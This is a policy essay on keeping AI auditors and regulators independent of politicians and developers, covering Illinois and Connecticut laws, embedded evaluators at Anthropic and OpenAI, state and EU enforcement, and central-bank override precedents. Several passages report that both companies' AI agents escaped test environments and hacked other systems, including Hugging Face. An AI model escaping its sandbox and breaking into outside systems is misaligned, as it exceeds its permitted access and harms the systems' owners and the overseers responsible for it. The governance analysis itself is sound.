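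The rating agency Standard & Poor's lowered the US government's credit rating in August 2011, and in 2013 the Justice Department sued it for fraud over its mortgage ratings. The company called the suit retaliation for the downgrade, but retracted the allegation when it settled for $1.375 billion in 2015. The fraud case had substance whatever the motive. An AI auditor that was too lenient with its clients would likewise give a hostile government good grounds to act against it.

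### Audits in Illinois, a pilot in Connecticut

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They will need an audit every year from 2028.

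The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the state decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the law would give a governor little power to block a critic's model.

The law does less to limit developers' influence over auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's text lets each company hire and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, which rules out the crudest deals seen in Gujarat. But a company that gets a harsh report can still look for a more lenient auditor the next year. It may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on company premises.

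The company then has 30 days to publish the report, after removing trade secrets and security-sensitive details. It must describe and justify the redactions where it can, but even the state attorney general gets only the redacted version. Fines cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for later ones, which is little for companies of this size. New York initially passed a similar provision, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but its amended law does not require audits.

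Connecticut is trying something closer to Freedman's idea. Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law on May 14, 2026, and its pilot for private verifiers starts in July 2027, according to BABL AI. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verifiers for the pilot, according to an official analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Fathom describes the scheme as voluntary and says verifiers will assess products against the state's safety standards.

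The governor appoints the head of that department, so politics could affect who gets the five places. Developers can stay out of the pilot, which protects them from biased verifiers but also lets careless developers avoid honest scrutiny.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access in autumn 2026, before any law required it. Both had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants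 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

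A House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 that it could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial reason for withholding it is believable. Outsiders still have to take METR's word for much of the report, though METR has less reason than Anthropic to mislead them.

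OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, each working within an agreed scope. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI had placed on its work, so that if it reports no problems, readers can judge whether those limits might be the reason.

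Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI was acting voluntarily.

METR avoids the payment problem fairly well. It took no money from Anthropic for the research assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

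METR's independence has other weak points. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. No politician appoints or licenses these evaluators, so they are hard to turn against a developer. But an administration that distrusted Anthropic could cite those ties as a reason to ignore a METR report that favoured the company.

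### US states as a second enforcer

California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws on frontier AI. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). If a president told federal agencies to leave a friendly developer alone, a state attorney general could still sue that developer. States can do much less about federal retaliation, because they cannot lift an export order or make the Pentagon buy a model.

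On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case has obvious grounds, since OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

Politics could still have influenced the decision to sue. Californians elect their attorney general, and the state's leaders are Democrats, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a pro-Trump group in 2025. None of this shows that the suit is retaliation. One useful comparison is with Anthropic, which has also disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. If the incidents were equally serious and California pursued only OpenAI, the state would need to explain the difference.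 California's coastal commissioners have already brought a businessman's politics into a regulatory decision, in the SpaceX case.

Adding enforcers also adds chances for abuse. If ten attorneys general each had an independent 5 percent chance of bringing a politically motivated case against a developer, the developer would have about a 40 percent chance of facing at least one. But each would have to persuade a judge before collecting a fine, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable within hours. No party controls every state, so a developer opposed by officials in one state may have support in another.

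The states are probably weaker against industry. Illinois chose its emergency management agency to administer its law, and the agency will have to compete with the developers for technical staff.

The Trump administration tried to override state AI laws in a December 2025 executive order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money. The president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Connecticut's legislature went ahead with AI legislation regardless.

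There is a reasonable case for one national rule. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork that developers must work through. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds less conflict, because the three frontier laws share a template and amount to a de facto national standard. Illinois would also let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard if that standard's audit requirements are at least as strict.

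The risk is that Congress overrides the state laws and leaves all enforcement to federal officials, who answer to the president.

### The European Commission and its trading partners

The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models, including those from American companies. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

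EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, which makes it hard for one prime minister with a grudge to direct a case. But the commissioners also negotiate trade deals and promote European industry, and the AI Office's staff work for them. The AI Act has no rule shielding the office's decisions on particular companies from the rest of the Commission.

The act sets a stricter standard for the authorities that each member state sets up, which must act "independently, impartially and without bias". But they have little say over frontier models, because only the Commission enforces the rules on those. The wording is also weaker than in EU data protection law, which requires "complete independence". The European Court of Justice relied on that phrase when it ruled against Hungary for cutting short its data protection commissioner's term, so the head of a national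 AI authority who was removed early might have a harder case.

Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Investigating them together would make it harder for either to argue that the Commission had singled it out. The Commission may still lose, since some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web.

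Foreign governments can put pressure on the Commission through trade. In September 2025 it postponed a fine against Google after its trade commissioner raised concerns, while the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on cars. It fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and Trump threatened new tariffs in response. That December the US trade representative's office threatened restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules, and named the French AI developer Mistral among its possible targets.

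Such pressure could make enforcement uneven even if every European official wanted to be fair. For example, a White House on bad terms with Anthropic might threaten tariffs over a fine on OpenAI but not over one on Anthropic.

The Commission is better equipped than the other bodies to resist developers. It can demand information and access, and impose fines large enough to matter. A panel of independent experts can also alert it to a dangerous model, which would make doing nothing harder to defend, although the Commission chooses the experts.

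### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. Ministers can change its leaders or priorities, and in February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a greater focus on crime and national security. It cannot fine a developer or block a model, so a minister who wanted to use it to punish a company could get little more than a damaging test report.

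Its dependence on the companies is a bigger weakness. It sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them, and a developer that disliked its reports could stop. On the day of the renaming, the department also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which gives the department some reason not to embarrass the company.

The United States could also cut off the institute's access. By its terms, the June 12 export order covered every foreign national, including British government testers. European inspectors would have the same problem. If they demanded access to a model covered by a similar order, the developer might have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties.

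### How the options compare

These judgments are rough, because most of the arrangements are less than a year old or have not started.

| Option | Resistance to politicians | Resistance to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer, as in Illinois | good, since no official chooses the auditor | poor, since the developer can switch |
| Auditor drawn by lot and paid from a pool | good if the law fixes the draw and the fee | good if someone repeats the tests |
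| Evaluators invited by the developer | good, but officials can ignore them | poor, since access can end at any time |
| US state enforcement | mixed, with many elected enforcers | mixed, with few technical staff |
| EU AI Office | mixed, since trade disputes can affect it | fairly good |
| National authorities under the AI Act | fairly good on paper | untested, with little power over frontier models |
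| Britain's AI Security Institute | poor, though it has little power to misuse | poor, since access is voluntary |

Auditors drawn by lot look best on both counts, but they only measure. Someone else has to act on a bad result, and every government body in the table has its own political interests. Freedman suggests making the measurements public so that Congress, the states and federal agencies can all use them. If European regulators used them too, a president who wanted to protect a friendly developer would have to explain why the others had acted on the same findings. But one careless or captured auditor could then mislead them all.

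## How can an insulated AI regulator be held to account?

Auditors can measure how dangerous a model is, but a public body has to decide how to respond. If the law protects that body from politicians, someone else has to be able to correct its mistakes.

### The democratic case against insulation

Suppose an independent AI regulator clears a model, and criminals use it to shut down hospitals in three cities. The president says, truthfully, that the law forbade any interference. Voters are furious but cannot vote out the regulator's seven members, who disagree about who was at fault and some of whom have years left to serve.

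In 1788, Alexander Hamilton warned that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", a passage the Supreme Court quoted in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that elections let people turn against a government without turning against the whole system of government. Because people can't vote out a regulator, he worries that its failures could eventually make them lose trust in that system.

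An unelected body can also block a policy that an elected government wants. During the Depression, Australia's treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted the government to spend more, but the head of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend it the money. The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* cites an economist who pointed out that the government had no way to overrule him.

Officials who don't answer to the president may depend on someone less visible instead. Congress sets the budgets of many US commissions every year, which gives its committees leverage over them. A committee chair whose state hosts a developer's data centres could use that leverage, and few voters outside the state would know the chair's name. The regulator might also depend on the industry for staff. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, favours an insulated AI regulator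 but admits that it would have to attract researchers worth $1.5 million a year to jobs paying $150,000. Some of these researchers would presumably expect to return to the industry later.

National security is another objection to insulating the regulator. Withdrawing a model could take away a tool that the armed forces are using, or reveal that the government knows about an attack. Elected leaders see the intelligence, deal with foreign governments and have to handle the consequences, so leaving them out of the decision is hard to justify.

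Finally, an insulated body can hide its errors. *Unelected Power* (Tucker 2018), a set of lecture slides on Tucker's book of the same name, describes bank supervision as a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insist that they can't publish the condition of a bank, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. AI testers could likewise insist that they can't publish what they find about a model's ability to attack computers. They may also become too cautious, because people harmed by a model they wrongly approved will complain loudly, while people who would have benefited from one they wrongly blocked may never know.

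### Replies to the case

Elections are an imprecise way to correct a decision about one AI model. Voters get one choice every few years, covering everything from taxes to wars, and a president in a final term can't run again. Voters also need to know what happened. Commerce Secretary Lutnick answered to an elected president when he restricted Anthropic's models, but voters couldn't see his evidence.

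Insulation also doesn't have to cover policy. Legislators could still change the rules or abolish the regulator, as long as they did so openly. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, argues that politicians who challenge an independent body should have to do so in a highly visible confrontation. Voters can then punish them if they only wanted to break a settled commitment.

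A minister who approved a bad decision has as much reason to hide it as an independent official would, and can also tell staff to keep quiet. The regulator's dependence on congressional committees is a harder problem. A multi-year budget would reduce this dependence, but would also weaken one of the few controls that elected politicians have left. Committees at least include both parties and can question officials in public.

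The strongest objection to an insulated regulator is national security. Intelligence agencies could brief testers who have security clearances, but testers can't weigh the risk of a cyberattack against a negotiation with China. Some decisions about AI models should therefore stay with elected leaders, though it is hard to decide which ones.

### Tucker's tests for delegating power

Tucker thinks the best reason to insulate an agency is to make a promise believable when politicians would be tempted to break it. He rejects the most common argument for independent agencies, that the subject is too technical for politicians, because experts can publish advice and let a politician decide.

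He would let a legislature delegate a decision to an insulated body only if it passes three main tests:

- The public broadly agrees on the purpose, and the legislature can state it clearly enough for outsiders to monitor.
- Politicians would have trouble keeping a promise to pursue that purpose.
- The body would not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's basic values.

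Tucker also says the body's members should vote after discussion, with one vote each, which spreads power and shows the public where members disagree. Tucker's other rules are that they should publish the principles they will follow, restrict people's freedom no more than the body's purpose requires, and disclose enough for legislators to decide whether to keep, change or repeal the system.

In a review of *Unelected Power*, the political philosopher Jens van 't Klooster (2019) finds the full list of conditions too demanding. He counts between 17 and more than 40, depending on how one divides them, and doubts that failing a single one makes a body illegitimate. He also doubts that central banks can avoid choices about who gains. The Bank of England estimated that its bond purchases after the financial crisis raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of households by about £3,000 each, and that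 of the wealthiest by about £350,000. The tests are probably more useful for comparing tasks than for passing or failing any one task.

### Three AI tasks, three answers

| Question | Testing models | Setting risk thresholds | Ordering a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the public agree on the purpose? | yes, accurate results | no | mostly, once the law defines the danger |
| Can outsiders monitor the work? | yes, by repeating tests | hardly | partly, by reviewing cases later |
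| Would politicians struggle to keep their promise? | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Does it avoid big choices about values and who gains? | mostly | no | only in routine cases |
| Who should decide? | an insulated body | legislators, with expert advice | an insulated body in routine cases, a minister in unforeseen ones |

Testing is the easiest part of oversight to justify insulating. Hardly anyone openly wants false results, but a government may be tempted to skew them to help a friend or hurt a critic. Insulating the testers also takes away little democratic control, because they only report what they find and elected officials can still disagree. Choosing what to test takes more judgment. Testing whether a model can help someone build biological weapons is uncontroversial, but measuring its political bias would draw the testers into a dispute about values.

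Risk thresholds fail because they set how much danger the public should accept in return for useful products, and reasonable people disagree about that. They also favor some developers over others, since a strict threshold may be easy for a rich developer to meet but ruinous for a small one.

Tucker's approach to banking suggests a way to divide this job. He would have politicians set or approve how resilient the financial system should be, and leave supervisors to work out what that requires of banks. Legislators could likewise decide that a model needs strong safeguards if it lets an amateur carry out attacks that used to take a professional team. Testers might find that this corresponds to 60 points on a hacking test, and lower the figure to 55 if cheap new software let weaker models do the same damage. Setting the score would still involve judgment, so testers should have to explain each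 change to the legislature. Canada's government and central bank renew their agreement on the inflation target every five years, but an AI threshold would probably need renewing every year or two.

Decisions to withdraw a model are harder to classify. Politicians are likely to be unreliable judges, since they may want to spare a popular product or remove one made by a critic. If a model clearly breaks a published rule, an insulated body can order the withdrawal without making any large choice about values. But the decision becomes political if the legislature never considered the danger, or if judging the danger depends on secret intelligence about a foreign government.

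Tucker proposes deciding in advance what happens in such emergencies. If a body needs powers it doesn't have, elected politicians could formally grant them for a limited time. If it has the legal power to do something that neither the public nor legislators contemplated, it should consult elected politicians before using it. In the United States, *Slaughter* probably prevents Congress from protecting officials who order withdrawals, but other countries could use this division.

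### How Canada got its override power

An override power lets a minister or legislature overrule an independent body, but only openly and in writing. Canada adopted one after a dispute over its central bank that all sides handled poorly.

James Coyne became governor of the Bank of Canada in the 1950s. As unemployment rose, critics blamed him for keeping interest rates too high, and he blamed the government's deficits. Coyne gave no speeches between June 1957 and October 1959, then gave 14 by June 1961, according to *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2008). He and the finance minister, Donald Fleming, wrote to each other often but never met to settle their differences.

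The law didn't specify who had final authority over monetary policy. In opposition in 1956, Fleming said a government could not escape responsibility for the Bank's actions, but as minister in 1961 he said the government had no power over the Bank and was not responsible for what it did. That position let him blame Coyne for high interest rates without having to choose a different policy.

The open conflict began over Coyne's pension, which the Bank's directors had raised from $12,000 to $25,000 a year in February 1960. In June 1961 the government introduced a one-sentence bill declaring the governor's office vacant. The House of Commons passed it without hearing Coyne, who protested in a public statement. Coyne (1961) accepted that the government was ultimately responsible for monetary policy and that Parliament was supreme, but complained that Fleming had kept him from appearing before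 the Commons. The Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, refused to pass the bill. Coyne took this as clearing his name and resigned in July.

Siklos later tested whether Coyne's policy had been too tight, using the economic figures available at the time. He found that the policy had been too tight for about two quarters, after which the Bank reversed course, and he judged the case against Coyne "not proven". He put most of the blame on the institutions, because the government had no lawful way to change the policy and so tried to remove Coyne.

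Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted on clearer rules before he took the job, and Parliament added them in 1967. The *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the finance minister and the governor to consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister can, with cabinet approval, give the governor a written directive that the Bank must follow. The directive must be in specific terms and apply for a specified period. The government must publish it immediately and put it before Parliament within 15 days, or within the first 15 sitting days if Parliament is not sitting at the time.

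No Canadian government has ever issued a directive to the Bank of Canada, and past governors have signalled that they would resign if they received one, according to MNI's *BOC Needs Better Legal Protection Of Its Autonomy-CD Howe*. In *Don't Take It for Granted*, Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025) propose making the directive power harder to abuse by requiring the minister to put a motion before Parliament first. They rejected abolishing the power because the government would then have to dismiss a governor for lack of "good behaviour", which could mean a long legal fight.

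### Do unused powers do anything?

Australia's treasurer can also overrule the central bank, but must give both houses of Parliament the order and the government's and the bank's accounts of the disagreement. No government has used this power either. A 2023 review recommended abolishing it, partly because most comparable countries have nothing like it. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, told the Senate inquiry that if the override were abolished, a government in a crisis would rush through new legislation. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, warned that ministers might instead put pressure on the bank in private. Parliament passed other reforms to the bank in late 2024 but kept the override, after a deal between the government and the Greens (The Nightly, *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*).

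Britain's version is narrower. *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Bank of England Act lets the Treasury direct the Bank only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury's order lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days. No British government appears to have used this power.

This record is hard to interpret. Ministers may have held back because an override would be embarrassing, or a central bank may sometimes have given way before a minister had to ask in writing. *Relations with government*, a study by the BIS, which central banks own, calls the override a useful "escape valve". Part of its explanation is that a respected governor might resign in protest, which would badly damage the government. An AI regulator's resignation would probably alarm far fewer people.

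An AI law could still borrow these rules. A minister who wanted to block or release a model against the regulator's decision would have to sign an order that named the model and gave reasons. The order would expire after 30 days, or after two weeks if the legislature had not approved it by then. The regulator would publish its own view alongside the order. If some reasons were secret, a legislative committee could read them in private.

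A minister who learned that criminals had bypassed a model's safeguards could then act the same day. A minister who wanted to punish a critic could do the same, but would have to invent a reason that the regulator could publicly contradict. That deters only a minister who fears embarrassment. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic on social media, so publicity would hardly have deterred them. An AI override can also target one company, unlike an interest rate, which affects everyone, and legislators who support that company's rivals may be happy to approve it. The company should therefore be able to challenge the order in court immediately, even if the legislature has approved it.

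### When a regulator trusts the careful firm too much

An insulated regulator might also go easy on a developer because it seems responsible. Many people who want to work on AI safety for the government will have friends at the companies that talk about it most, and they may give those companies the benefit of the doubt when reading their long safety reports. The regulator could also copy a threshold from one company's safety policy, which that company would already meet while its rivals had to reorganize. Favouring a firm for its reputation is a form of capture, even if no money changes hands and everyone means well.

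In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic rejected the accusation. As a political opponent of the company, Sacks was not a neutral judge, but a company can sincerely believe in safety rules that also hurt its competitors.

Aviation shows how much harm misplaced trust can do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The public learned of this estimate from a congressional hearing in December 2019. The FAA belongs to a cabinet department, and Congress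 had encouraged it to delegate more work to manufacturers, so political control does not reliably prevent misplaced trust.

Several tools could catch such favouritism in an AI regulator, though each has gaps.

- **Audits.** An outside team could repeat a random sample of tests and mark the written results without knowing which company built the model. Experts may still recognize a model from its answers.
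- **Published reasons.** These can show that the regulator accepted one company's promise and demanded proof from another, if it has to compare similar cases.
- **Inspectors general.** These are watchdogs inside US agencies who can read internal files and interview staff. One could check whether testers spent fewer hours attacking a trusted company's model, or were discussing jobs there. But a president can remove the watchdogs too, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.
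- **Legislative hearings.** Rival companies and dissenting testers can bring out facts that the regulator would rather not discuss. Rivals also have an interest in exaggerating, and legislators may prefer a dramatic accusation to a technical answer.

Reviewing outcomes could reveal a bias that the testers don't know they have. Suppose Developer A has a reputation for caution and Developer B does not, and each has four models that barely passed. Outside experts spend the same amount of time attacking each model, and find 12 serious flaws in A's models and 4 in B's. This suggests that the testers applied a lower standard to A. The review has to concentrate on borderline cases because, if A also has many excellent models, an average across all of them could hide a few bad approvals. The numbers in this example are small enough that the gap could be due to chance. If flaws were equally likely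 in both companies' models and occurred independently, a gap at least this large would appear about 8 percent of the time.

A regulator worried about looking lenient could wrongly punish a developer for being candid. A developer that publishes its failures will look worse than one that doesn't. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incidents would make the comparison fairer.

### What each layer of insulation costs

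| Layer | Cost in speed | Cost in democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed five-year term for the head | little | a new government waits two and a half years on average to choose its own |
| For-cause removal protection | a lawsuit may delay the removal of a bad official | voters' representatives can't remove someone just for poor judgment |
| Board instead of a single head | members need time to meet and vote | voters find it harder to know whom to blame |
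| Funding outside the yearly budget | little | legislators lose a regular chance to demand changes |
| Ban on instructions in individual cases | a minister with urgent intelligence has to persuade the regulator | elected leaders can't correct a particular mistake |

The delay a board causes is fairly easy to reduce. One member could sign an emergency order that expires after 72 hours unless the others confirm it. Where the law bans ministers from instructing the regulator, an override would restore some control, but it would also give a hostile minister another tool.

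A government loses much more control when a law combines these protections. If the regulator's leaders have fixed terms and secure jobs, and the regulator has its own money and can't be instructed by ministers, a government that thinks the regulator is making serious mistakes may have to change the law to intervene. This may be tolerable for a body that only tests models, because others can ignore its findings, but it is much harder to accept for one that can take a product away from millions of people.

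Legislators could make the regulator's powers expire every five years unless they voted to renew them, which would force a public debate about its record. But a government that disliked the regulator could then strip it of its powers by letting them expire.
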